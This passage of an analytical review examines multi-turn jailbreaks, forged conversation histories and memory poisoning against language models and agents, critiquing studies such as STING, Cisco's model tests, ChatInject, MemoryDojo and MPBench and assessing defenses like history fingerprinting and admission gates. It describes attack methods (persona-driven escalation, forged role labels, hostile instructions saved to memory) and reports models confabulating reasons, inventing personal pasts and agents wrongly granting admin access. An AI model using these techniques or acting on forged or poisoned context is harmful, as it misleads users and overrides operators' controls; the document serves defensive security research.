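The later turns still had some effect. Shuffling the earlier parts of the conversation or cutting some of them substantially reduced compliance, even with the final request unchanged. Some of the reduction may have occurred because a shuffled conversation is confusing whether or not it is harmful. Keeping only the last two parts produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every step adds a little more pressure.

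I would not treat the refusal signal as a complete explanation. X-Teaming and another attack, ActorAttack, left the signal clearly positive, yet succeeded on 85.5% and 79.0% of the HarmBench requests against this model, compared with 89.0% for STAR. The signal is also low in harmless technical discussions and creative writing. All the internal measurements come from one small model released in 2024.

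### STING's tests of agents

With agents, escalation may lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text. STING attacks an agent with several cooperating models. One generates a harmless-looking persona and divides a harmful task into phases. Another talks to the agent as that persona, while two judges check each reply, one for refusal and the other for completion of the current phase. If the agent refuses, the attacker tries a different approach. A plan can take up to ten turns, and STING can try up to ten plans.

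The tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents have simulated tools. The 176 scenarios cover 44 harmful behaviours, each worded in four ways. An agent's score reflects how many handwritten checks it satisfies, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. The table gives average scores, out of 100, for English prompts and models from 2025.

| Agent's model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
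|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

With ten plans, the scores of the first three models roughly doubled, while GPT-5.1's rose by 40% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 11%. EPFL's account of the study, *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, describes some agents as twice as likely to complete harmful tasks. That is slightly too strong, because the score gives partial credit. An agent can double its score on a task by finishing it instead of half-finishing it.

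A bigger problem is that the researchers compared the best score from up to ten plans with the result of one direct prompt, which gave the attacker more chances to succeed with the plans. A fairer baseline would keep the best result from ten differently worded single prompts. The increases for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 are probably too large for extra chances to explain entirely. With five plans, Gemini 3 Flash's increase of 1.7 points is well within the margin of error.

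Talokar and colleagues do take the number of attempts seriously in another part of their analysis. Let Dis(s) be the share of tasks on which at least one of the first s plans has succeeded. They add these shares together:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

A task adds ten to the sum if the first plan works and one if only the tenth works, and the sum is then averaged over all the tasks. Two agents that both fail eventually can therefore get different scores if one takes more plans to break. The measure counts plans, each with its own conversation, so it can't show whether an agent weakens from turn to turn within a conversation.

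The study's other comparison is the strongest evidence that multiple turns aren't enough by themselves. The researchers gave X-Teaming, which was designed for chatbots, the same tools and up to five plans. It scored lower than the single prompt on every model, including GPT-5.1 (5.0 against 24.3) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2 against 16.0). An attack that is very good at extracting harmful text can still fail to get an agent to carry out a task. STING's advantage must come partly from how it plans and adapts. A later section discusses whether the small steps are needed.

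### Cisco's tests of commercial models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco's AI security team, tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The team ran 2,006 single prompts on each model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. The multi-turn attacks used strategies such as role-play, reframing a request after a refusal, and gradual escalation. Selected success rates show how much the models differed.

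| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4's rate is nine times higher in the second column than in the first, but the difference isn't a setup effect. The single prompts and the multi-turn attacks were separate collections, so the models weren't answering the same requests with and without a history. The problem is clearest with Amazon's three models, which all did better against the multi-turn attacks, by 26 to 35 points. The more likely explanation is that the single prompts included tricks to which these models were especially vulnerable, though it is possible that conversation makes them safer.

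The report does show that a model's result on single prompts is a poor guide to how it will handle an attacker who can reply. Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning were almost equally vulnerable to the single prompts but were at opposite ends of the multi-turn ranking.

Escalation was the least successful of the five strategies, with a success rate of 20.04% across all the models. Role-play was the most successful, at 29.89%. The choice of model made a far bigger difference. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. On these figures, a company would reduce its exposure more by choosing a different model than by concentrating its defenses on one kind of attack.

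Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, halved Grok's multi-turn rate. Talokar and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 14.5% lower on harmful tasks in English than the ordinary version. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly safer with medium reasoning than with high. Perhaps reasoning lets a model consider where a conversation is heading, but neither study tested this.

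The exact figures may be unreliable. Conley and Chang don't describe how people or programs decided which attacks had succeeded, and they didn't recheck those decisions. The multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or fewer than 100 per model. Attacks within the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the stated margins of error are probably too narrow.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. In a blog post about the report, Cisco argues that companies need protection outside the model and says that the findings should inform "capabilities like those in our product Cisco AI Defense". The tests covered models without the filters or system prompts that a finished product might have, which is when a buyer would most need Cisco's product, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed against real products. Cisco's interest doesn't make the measurements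 wrong, and a company that only wanted to frighten customers wouldn't invent large differences between models, with several doing fairly well.

### Professionals who ask the same questions

A hospital toxicologist might tell a model her job, then ask how a poison acts, how quickly it acts, and what dose a patient could survive. Her questions become more specific because that is how people work through a problem. An attacker pretending to be a toxicologist could produce the same transcript.

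Li and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. Because ordinary technical discussions also have a low refusal signal, they recommend also checking whether the assigned role has a growing influence on the model's replies. They state that harmless conversations don't show both signs together, but they report no test of this in their main experiments. I doubt it would hold for the toxicologist, who does have a professional role and keeps returning to it. Her opening message also fits their other suggested warning sign, a professional persona combined with mild wording in the first couple of turns.

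STING provides some evidence on how much caution reduces a model's helpfulness. Adding a safety instruction to Qwen3-Next's system prompt reduced its score on harmful tasks by 37.3% on average across seven languages, and its score on harmless ones by only 5.8%. But the harmless tasks each came in a single message, and none involved a person with a good reason to ask increasingly sensitive questions. The instruction could make the model much less helpful to such a person than the 5.8% drop suggests.

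Even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest people if attackers were rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations with deepening technical questions are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. It would flag 9 attacks and about 200 honest conversations. At those rates, a flag might justify a closer look at the conversation, but not automatic refusal.

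A more promising approach is to judge the last request as if it had come first. If the model would have answered the toxicologist's final question at the outset, given the same explanation of her work, the earlier questions are no reason to refuse now, and if it would have refused, they are usually no reason to comply.

However, informed follow-up questions are evidence of expertise, and they used to be harder to fake than a job title. They are weaker evidence now that an attacker can have another language model write them, as STING does. How much this matters depends on the information requested. If an answer would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the model shouldn't give it just because the user seems to be an expert. But toxicology textbooks list the survivable dose of a common drug, and refusing to discuss it would probably hinder the doctor more than the poisoner.

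## False claims about what was said earlier

Trust priming and gradual escalation take time because the attacker has to create a real history. An attacker can instead use false history, which is an untrue account of earlier turns. This can be as simple as telling the model that it agreed to something ten minutes ago when it didn't.

### Four things called false memory

People use the term "false memory" for four different things, and only some of them are useful to an attacker.

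A user may make a false claim about earlier turns, for example that the model has already confirmed the user's identity. Anyone who can type a message can try this. The earlier turns are normally still in the transcript, so the model can check the claim unless the software has cut or summarised them to save space.

An attacker may also forge messages, so that the transcript contains a reply the model never wrote or a permission the user never gave. This requires a way to write to the transcript, but a model that checks the transcript will find the forged message there.

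The other two are forms of confabulation, in which the model itself produces the untrue account. If asked to explain a reply it didn't choose, the model may invent a reason. It may also invent a personal past, such as a childhood or a pet. An attacker can't plant either directly, but one who has forged a reply can ask the model to explain it. Any justification the model invents then becomes a genuine part of the transcript and could make the forgery more convincing at later turns. An invented past mostly misleads the user, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use it as a setup phase.

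### Why a forged reply looks genuine

A person shown a forged letter in their own handwriting can try to remember whether they wrote it, but a chat model has only the transcript. When it writes a reply, it computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and that token is the only lasting record of the choice. Providers often save the model's intermediate calculations to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation, but these depend only on the text, so they would be the same if someone had pasted the reply in.

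The software that assembles the request labels each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, but nothing in the text proves that these labels are correct. A model can therefore detect a forged reply only if it is inconsistent with the rest of the conversation or unlike what the model would have written.

### Ways into the transcript

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) showed that even users of ordinary chat apps could sometimes fake the conversation history by typing text that ChatGPT and Llama models of the time treated as earlier messages.

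Some websites have made it much easier to forge earlier turns. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 chatbot plugins, which website owners install to answer visitors' questions. Eight of them, used on about eight thousand websites, didn't check that the conversation history sent back by the visitor's browser was genuine, so a visitor could rewrite it. According to the summary in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026), forged histories made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

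The importance of that ratio depends on the starting rate. An attack that works 2% of the time would instead work 6% to 16% of the time, and one that works 10% of the time would work 30% to 80% of the time. The forgeries also included fake system messages, which carry the developer's authority, so the ratio doesn't show how much forged model replies contribute. Still, the finding makes some laboratory attacks look more realistic, because a visitor to one of these websites could have replaced the model's refusals with harmless replies, as STAR did.

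Outsiders can forge messages as well. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, ICLR 2026) studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in tool output such as the text of a web page. Models should give such text less authority than a message from the user or developer. The attack adds forged role labels so that part of the page looks like a separate message from someone with more authority. *ChatInject* reports that this raised the success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The attack also worked on closed commercial models, and adding defensive instructions to the prompt was largely ineffective.

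### Five routes for the same falsehood

Two studies from late 2026 tested how much it matters where a false claim appears. The original study, *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026), used ten facts from mathematics, physics, history, chemistry and geography, ranging from 1 + 1 = 2 to the length of the longest straight line over water. Each conversation had 15 turns. The model answered basic questions about a fact in the first four turns, received a false version of it in the fifth, and then got ten standard follow-up questions.

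The researchers ran 500 conversations on each of three models in June and July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged whether each reply accepted the false claim. A human reviewer agreed with all 120 labels in a sample, but had seen the labels before judging the replies. The table shows the share of replies from the fifth turn onwards that accepted the claim.

| How the false claim arrived | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
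|---|---|---|---|
| Forged earlier reply from the model | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| User's false account of the model's earlier reasoning | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Journal article cited by the user | 0.0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Text presented as a retrieved document | 0.0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| Instruction to treat the claim as true | 0.0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

The top two rows are false history, and they had the least effect. (Giovanny and colleagues call the second route a "reasoned argument", but the user's message says that the argument came from the model.)

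The follow-up study comes close to measuring the setup effect of the forged reply. In that study, a program restored the real reply before the model read the transcript, but the user's next question still contained the false claim. GLM-4.5-Air accepted the claim in 2.7% of replies, compared with 2.5% when the forged reply was left in place. Gemini accepted it in 0.0%, compared with 0.1%. The forged reply made no measurable difference in this comparison, which is imperfect because the two studies used different versions of the DeepSeek judge.

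These results don't show that forged replies are harmless, because this forgery was easy to reject. The researchers replaced only the fourth answer, so the transcript still contained the model's correct answer from the first turn. The user's next message also attributed the false claim to the model's first response, and a careful reader could see that this attribution was wrong. The models also knew most of the facts very well. Of the 28 replies in which GLM accepted the claim after a forged reply, 24 were about the longest line over water, probably the most obscure of the ten facts.

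In a smaller test in the original study, Giovanny and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a two-turn conversation containing the false claim and asked for only the answer. For 1 + 1, the probability of the correct answer fell from almost 100% to about 44%, and the model answered 1. It still answered correctly on the other four facts tested. The correct answers around the false claim may therefore have contributed to GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score in the longer conversations.

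An attacker has little reason to forge arithmetic. A forged message is more useful when it concerns something the model can get only from the transcript, such as whether the user approved a payment. Neither study tested claims of this kind. Forged replies can also supply text for the model to continue, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, where the forgery didn't need to change what the model treated as fact.

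#### What the higher rates mean

The 94.0% and 84.2% in the last row may not represent failures. The instruction described the conversation as a hypothetical exercise and told the model to stay within it, so a model that played along wasn't necessarily deceived. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate obedience from belief. The replies still pose some risk if an agent acts on them. In 91% of Gemini's replies and 73% of GLM's, the model not only repeated the claim but also invented justifications for it, such as axioms and treaties.

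The researchers treat the gap between 68.2% and 23.5% on Gemini as the clearest evidence that the model judges a claim by its source. Both messages cited a journal, but one presented the text as a document the system had retrieved and told the model to answer strictly from the supplied material. The other asked the model to restate the fact and say how confident it was. This difference in tasks could explain some of the gap.

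The results were also less stable than their reported precision implies. The main tests always used the model's most probable next token, so the ten repeats of each conversation may have been nearly identical. When the researchers allowed some randomness, GLM's rate for the retrieved document rose from 15.8% to 100%, though this test covered only six conversations per setting and two of the ten facts. I would be wary of their conclusion that GLM is relatively safe when it works from retrieved documents.

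Their description of GLM as quick to recover has a similar problem. They count a conversation as recovered if at least one later reply rejected the false claim. This happened in 94.5% of the affected conversations, but in 81.4% of those, the model later accepted the claim again. In the median affected conversation, it accepted the claim in about 82% of replies from the fifth turn onwards.

#### Asking the model whether the words were its own

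The script's eighth turn was a question about whether the model had originally produced the false reasoning. This could have been the most informative question in either study, but both papers include the answers only in the overall acceptance rate and don't report how often a model said the reasoning was its own.

When a model is asked whether it made an earlier statement, the correct answer depends on how the false claim entered the conversation. If a user or document falsely attributes the statement to the model, the transcript shows that the model didn't write it, and a model that says it did is confabulating. If researchers forged the model's reply, the statement appears under the model's own label, so a model that says it wrote the statement is correctly reading an inaccurate transcript.

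### What the coverage theorem proves

The follow-up study proposes a set of checks and a "coverage theorem" about what they can catch. The study divides the model's input into the stored history, outside content such as retrieved documents, and the current prompt, then classifies each attack by the part it needs to alter. For example, if nobody could change the stored history, an attack that depends on forged messages would fail.

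The server checks the history with a hash function h, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. After each turn, it stores d = h(H), where H is the history so far. Before the next turn, it computes h(H′) for the history H′ it is about to send to the model. If h(H′) ≠ d, someone has changed the text, and the server restores its last clean copy. An unchanged history always passes. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint, so the check catches even a one-character change.

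For outside content, a second check compares each document's recorded source and role with a list of approved ones. The theorem states that the two checks block every attack on their own part of the input and raise no false alarms. This is true under the paper's assumptions, but most of it follows directly from the definitions. The assumptions do a lot of work:

- The attacker can't alter the stored fingerprints, the list of approved sources or the program that assembles the prompt.
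- Each attack makes a single change to a single part of the input.
- Only unauthorised changes count. If the system itself saves something false, the check will protect the falsehood.
- A false document must have something wrong with its recorded source. If an attacker has compromised an approved website, the check sees nothing unusual.

The paper also tested the check without the protection in the first assumption. The simulated attacker could replace the stored fingerprint as well as the history, and the check caught none of 20 attacks.

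Giovanny and colleagues also claim that no outside filter can detect malicious instructions in the prompt without false alarms. They call the claim informal, and their argument for it is weak. They ask the reader to imagine two prompts with different wording but identical effects, then say that a filter could not tell them apart. But a filter could detect the different wording, and if the effects are identical, it doesn't need to treat the prompts differently. The conclusion may still be right for the simpler reason that an honest user and an attacker can send the same words.

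In tests, the history check flagged all 126 altered histories on each of two models and none of 600 unaltered ones, as the mathematics predicts. However, half of the 126 came from the route in which the user gives a false account of the model's reasoning. According to the published script, the replacement reply in those conversations was true, and the false claim was in the user's next message. So the check detected a harmless edit but missed the false claim. By the paper's definition, this is a prompt attack, since a user can misdescribe an unaltered history.

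A second theorem covers attacks split into fragments that each look harmless to every check. The researchers tested such attacks in 120 conversations, and none triggered an alert. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of replies that accepted the false claim rose from 19.5% with three fragments to 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. Another version that used forged reasoning never succeeded.

### Words put in a model's mouth

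Models can sometimes detect that a reply isn't theirs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He inserted an out-of-place word into a reply from Claude, as though the model had written it, and then asked whether the word was intentional. Claude usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding the pattern associated with the inserted word to the model's internal calculations for the preceding text, as if the model had already been thinking of the word. This made Claude more likely to accept the word as intended, and it could invent a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have this effect.

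This result is compatible with the claim that a model has no record of what it wrote. As the model processes the earlier text, it computes what is likely to come next, and it can compare the inserted word with those calculations. It can therefore judge whether the word fits without remembering whether it chose the word. A forged reply that closely resembles what the model would have written should pass the same test. Lindsey also found the ability unreliable, so it is a poor basis for a defence.

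An ordinary attacker can't edit a model's internal calculations, but might achieve part of the same effect by forging several earlier messages that lead naturally to the false reply. The experiment didn't test this.

#### An invented life story

A model can also invent a past for itself when nobody has forged anything. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) studied conversations in which a user describes a personal experience and invites the model to respond in kind. An unnamed reasoning model made up autobiographical details in 36% of its replies and 39% of the reasoning it wrote before replying. Its claims included pets, a working-class childhood and a recent break-up.

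The invitation was essential, since the rate was close to zero in an earlier test where users leaned on the model for support but didn't invite it to share anything. The instructions also mattered. With a plain assistant prompt, the rate was 22%, which suggests that role-play explains some but not all of the behaviour. When Chen told the model that it had no personal past, the rate fell from 39% to 1%. Adding an unrelated rule did not cause a similar drop.

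Chen calls this deception because a model has no life to describe and the user is disclosing something real. It is unclear whether it also makes users more dependent on the model. The test used 19 pairs of dialogues and gave a Bayes factor of about 1.1, which means the data fitted both answers almost equally well.

### Histories kept by the server

The remedy for forged messages is to keep the conversation history on a server, where the user can't edit it, and accept only the newest message from the browser. If the browser has to store the history, the server can sign it with a secret key and reject any copy whose signature doesn't match. The signature should also cover the conversation ID and turn number. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a genuine history from a different conversation, or an old copy from before a refusal.

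The two contamination studies show that such a check works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how much harm it prevents. In the original study's test on Gemini, the check caught every forged reply, but even without it the model accepted the false claim in fewer than 1% of replies. The plugin study gives a stronger reason to use the check because it found that forged histories worked against chatbots in actual use.

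Fingerprinting should add little delay, because computing a fingerprint takes microseconds. The follow-up study measured a median delay of 11.6% per turn on Gemini and 13.8% on GLM, above its target of 5%. But the delay on GLM was over three seconds, so most of it must have come from something else, perhaps variation in the providers' response times.

Verifying the history guarantees only that the text matches what the server stored. It doesn't detect a false claim in the user's next message. If the model accepts that claim, its reply becomes part of the genuine history, which the server then protects from alteration. Forged role labels in a web page also get through, because the server stores whatever the tool returned. Removing those labels from tool output requires a separate step. Verification also doesn't catch gradual escalation, in which every message is authentic, or false entries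 that an agent saves for later sessions.

Filters that check the newest message could cover some of this gap, but the follow-up study found problems with them. Four standard defences flagged between 35% and 50% of harmless conversations. Two others, which were more selective, flagged none and reduced Gemini's acceptance of the override instruction to zero. However, they made little difference when the researchers stated the same false claim as an accepted fact, without the tell-tale formatting. Gemini accepted it in 48.6% of replies with no filter and in 49.5% and 47.7% with the two filters.

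Developers can do more about false claims of permission, because an agent can check them outside the conversation. If a user says a manager approved a payment earlier, the agent can look for the approval in the company's payment system, which nobody can change by messaging the agent.

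## False memories stored for later sessions

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile entries into the store an agent consults in later sessions. These entries can influence work that starts long after the original conversation has ended, whereas a forged message affects only the conversation that contains it. Memory systems also distort and invent entries themselves, so a false entry isn't always the result of an attack.

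### How an agent remembers

When a session ends, the memory software goes through the record, including the user's request, the agent's replies and the tool results. It usually has a language model pick out what seems worth keeping and rewrite it as short facts, notes or links in a graph. The software then stores these entries or uses them to update older ones. When the next session begins, it looks for entries related to the new request and gives them to the model with the request.

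*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines the two operations as M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t). The update U combines the old store M_{t−1} with the record τ_t of session t. The retrieval ρ uses the user's request x_t to select the context c_t that the model reads.

A false entry can come from a document the agent read, from an error in the rewriting, or from a session in which the agent acted on an existing false entry and the software saved the result. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every invoice from then on. The setup phase is the session in which the agent reads the email. The exploitation step can be an ordinary request that the victim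 makes weeks later, with no further action by the attacker.

### One hostile instruction, many sessions

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, whereas earlier benchmarks, such as AgentLAB, mostly kept the memory system fixed. They added one hostile instruction to one tool result in the first session and did not tamper with later sessions. The agent worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. It ran on GPT-5.6 Luna (2026), which also served as the judge.

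| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Acted on in later sessions | Acted on, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Most of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so they differed mainly in what happened afterwards. With A-MEM, the agent retrieved the instruction in 89.8% of later sessions and acted on it in 23.4% of those, which is 21.0% of all later sessions. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall rate for all five systems, so the agents apparently almost never did what the attacker wanted unless they had retrieved the instruction. This provides a rough baseline for the setup effect, although sessions with and without the retrieved instruction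 also involved different tasks.

For the adapted attack, GPT-5.6 Sol received a description of the memory system and revised the instruction over several rounds of trials. With Letta, the share of retrievals that led to the hostile action rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, the influence faded with four of the systems but stayed at about 15% with Letta, which permanently keeps some of its memory in the model's context. When the researchers first filled Letta's memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent never acted on the instruction in a later session. With Memora it did so in 5.3% of later sessions, but at least once in 45% of the sequences. These lower rates are probably closer to practice, because an agent that has been in use for months would also have a full memory.

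### Ways into the store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, which is the only channel that needs text that looks like a command. It may follow a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant, and decide what qualifies. It may summarise a conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends. It may also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

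The study lists nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable:

- Two concern the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source said what.
- Two concern the prompts, which describe vaguely what to save and don't tell the model to treat untrusted sources differently when it summarises.
- Five concern the software. It doesn't check entries before storing them, it mixes all sources in one context, and it lets outsiders trigger a summary by supplying long text. It also doesn't check new skills, and it may treat a poisoned skill as proven each time the skill runs without an error.

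Dash and colleagues also built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases in six classes. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B (2025). After each attack, a language-model judge checked whether the hostile content had been written to the agent's memory. They then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the stored content influenced the agent. In the table, "written and used" is the product of the study's two rates.

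| Attack class | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, written and used | HERMES, written | HERMES, written and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that waits for a common user reply | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
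| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

The study's "attack success rate" measures only whether a poisoned entry was stored, so its averages of 34% for OpenClaw and 67% for HERMES overstate how often attacks changed what the agent did. The averages for "written and used" are about 5% and 43%, respectively. The test somewhat favoured the attacker even on this measure, because the follow-up question was always about the subject of the poisoned entry. These averages also include any cases in which the agent would have given the same answer with a clean memory.

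Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that save and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison. HERMES has a looser saving policy than OpenClaw and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. This explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways. A stronger test would change only the saving policy or only the retrieval method within one agent.

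### From "a colleague thinks" to a fact

Suppose a teacher tells her assistant agent, "A colleague thinks the museum trip has moved to Thursday." The memory software uses a model to extract short, self-contained facts, and the model writes, "The museum trip is on Thursday." The software then replaces an older entry that says Wednesday. Two weeks later the teacher asks for a coach, and the agent books one for Thursday. The stored entry doesn't mention the colleague or the doubt, so the agent has no reason to check.

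*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied this kind of rewriting in two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Each was given a casual remark that an employee called Alice had become an administrator, when she was only allowed to view files. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact. An access-control agent then granted every request that a real administrator could have made. This happened with all five models tested, which dated from 2024 to 2026 and included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini.

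Kwon also gave the agents memories directly, varying the wording. Naming a user as the source made no difference to four of the five models, and a false reference to an official record made no difference to any of them. The word "probably" in a memory stopped both Claude models from granting access and reduced wrongful grants by at least half on the other three. The word "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five.

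The evidence that the two products remove doubt is weaker than the paper's summary implies. All five versions of the remark that Kwon published state the promotion without a "probably" or an "I think", so they show only that the products drop the speaker and the casual tone. A smaller test of Zep, which stores memories as a graph, did include doubtful remarks. Zep turned rumours into flat facts for 11 of 12 people and dropped the source of an attributed claim for all 12, but it didn't turn "probably" into a flat fact for any of them. In the museum example, the mention of the colleague would probably disappear from the store, but the doubt might survive.

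An entry can also be true when the software saves it and become false later. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alice lost her administrator role in a session that the memory system never received. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same session as the original remark, the agent granted none.

### Accurate memories and imaginary ones

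Even an accurate memory entry can mislead a model. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 test cases in which an earlier conversation pushes the model towards a wrong answer to a later question. The model might carry a rule into a task where it no longer applies, repeat a method that worked before, or avoid a correct answer that was once harshly criticized. In a fourth group, the history contains an absurd safety claim, to test whether the model applies it to a real question.

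Gemini 3 Flash Preview (2025) scored 85.2% without memory and between 54.7% and 71.2% with either the full history or one of four memory systems. The scores combine correctness with format, relevance and efficiency, so the gap isn't purely a difference in failure rates.

The researchers also tested a similar history without the trap, a control that many studies of setup attacks lack. In one case, the history says that a standard emergency drug is unsafe for one particular child, and the user abuses the model for recommending it. The model then withholds the drug from a different child who needs it. Across cases of this type, Gemini scored 86.7% with no history, 84.3% with the medical facts but no abuse, and 69.4% with the abuse. Most of the loss therefore came from the history's content, not its length. The scores don't show how often memory causes harm in ordinary use, since Wang and colleagues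 designed the cases as a stress test.

Users can also refer to shared memories that never existed. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 questions of this kind, built from plausible but false versions of a user's past. A language-model judge scored how well each reply resisted the false memory, with 100 meaning full rejection. GPT-4o mini (2024) scored 68.5 without a memory system and between 22.2 and 26.8 across four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) scored only 26.4 without a memory system, and its score fell to between 14.0 and 17.1 with one.

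A likely reason is that the search finds real memories that resemble the false one, and the model takes the resemblance as confirmation. The model also sees only the entries the search returned, so it can't conclude from a missing entry that something never happened. If it agrees with the user, the next memory update could save the imaginary event as a fact, although OP-Bench doesn't test this.

### Planted or invented

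An investigator has to compare a false entry with its source to find out where the falsehood came from. If the source contains the same falsehood, the memory system copied it accurately, and an attacker or an honest mistake introduced it. If the source contains only a weaker claim, or nothing on the subject, the system distorted or invented the entry.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, examined such failures in long conversations with no attacker. They define a factuality error as a wrong answer when the conversation contained the right one, and an unverifiability error as an answer given when the conversation didn't contain enough evidence. They traced 97.7% of the unverifiability errors to the writing stage, where unsupported claims entered the store, and 63.8% of the factuality errors to retrieval, where entries on the same topic often crowded out the right one.

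These classes don't detect poisoning, because they treat the conversation as the truth. If an agent read a hostile email, saved its claim accurately and repeated it later, Ha and colleagues' method would count the answer as correct. Identifying an attack also requires judging whether the source was entitled to make the claim. A stranger, for example, has no authority to set the user's preferences by email.

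### The remedies and their costs

#### Checks before an entry is admitted

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) have a language model repeatedly rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports a proposed memory entry. The system admits the entry only if the average rating reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend a threshold of 0.7 and five ratings, which add about 0.26 to 0.36 seconds per entry, depending on the model.

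In the tests, half of the proposed entries contained a planted error. With Qwen2.5-32B (2024), the gate reduced the share of admitted entries that were false from 50% to 34.1% on one set of real conversations, 36.7% on another and 1.2% on synthetic text. On the first set, it blocked about 70% of the false entries but also 42% of the correct ones. On the second, it rejected only 7% of the correct entries but admitted 22 of the 41 false ones.

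Both tests on real conversations also made the gate's task easier than it would normally be, because Zhang and Li had already placed the correct facts in memory, where the gate could compare them with the false versions. A false claim on a subject that memory doesn't cover would not conflict with anything stored there.

Dash and colleagues tried checking the incoming text instead, with four filters designed to catch prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or other obvious signs, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve its overall detection rate.

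#### Source labels and second sources

In Kwon's access-control test, labeling mem0's entries "unverified" reduced the share of requests wrongly granted from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrongful grants, but the agent then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct.

Asking the extraction model to preserve doubt worked better. Wrongful grants based on doubtful remarks fell from 45% to 10%, while the share of requests referred to a human rose from 35% to 70%. Agents with access to an official staff directory made no mistakes on any of the three models tested. This approach requires an extra lookup and someone to keep the directory accurate, and Kwon tested only an accurate directory.

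All these labels were words in the model's input, so an attacker can imitate them. Dash and colleagues propose that the software itself record where each entry came from and restrict entries from untrusted sources. Such a record would be harder to forge, but they haven't tested this approach.

#### Separate types of memory

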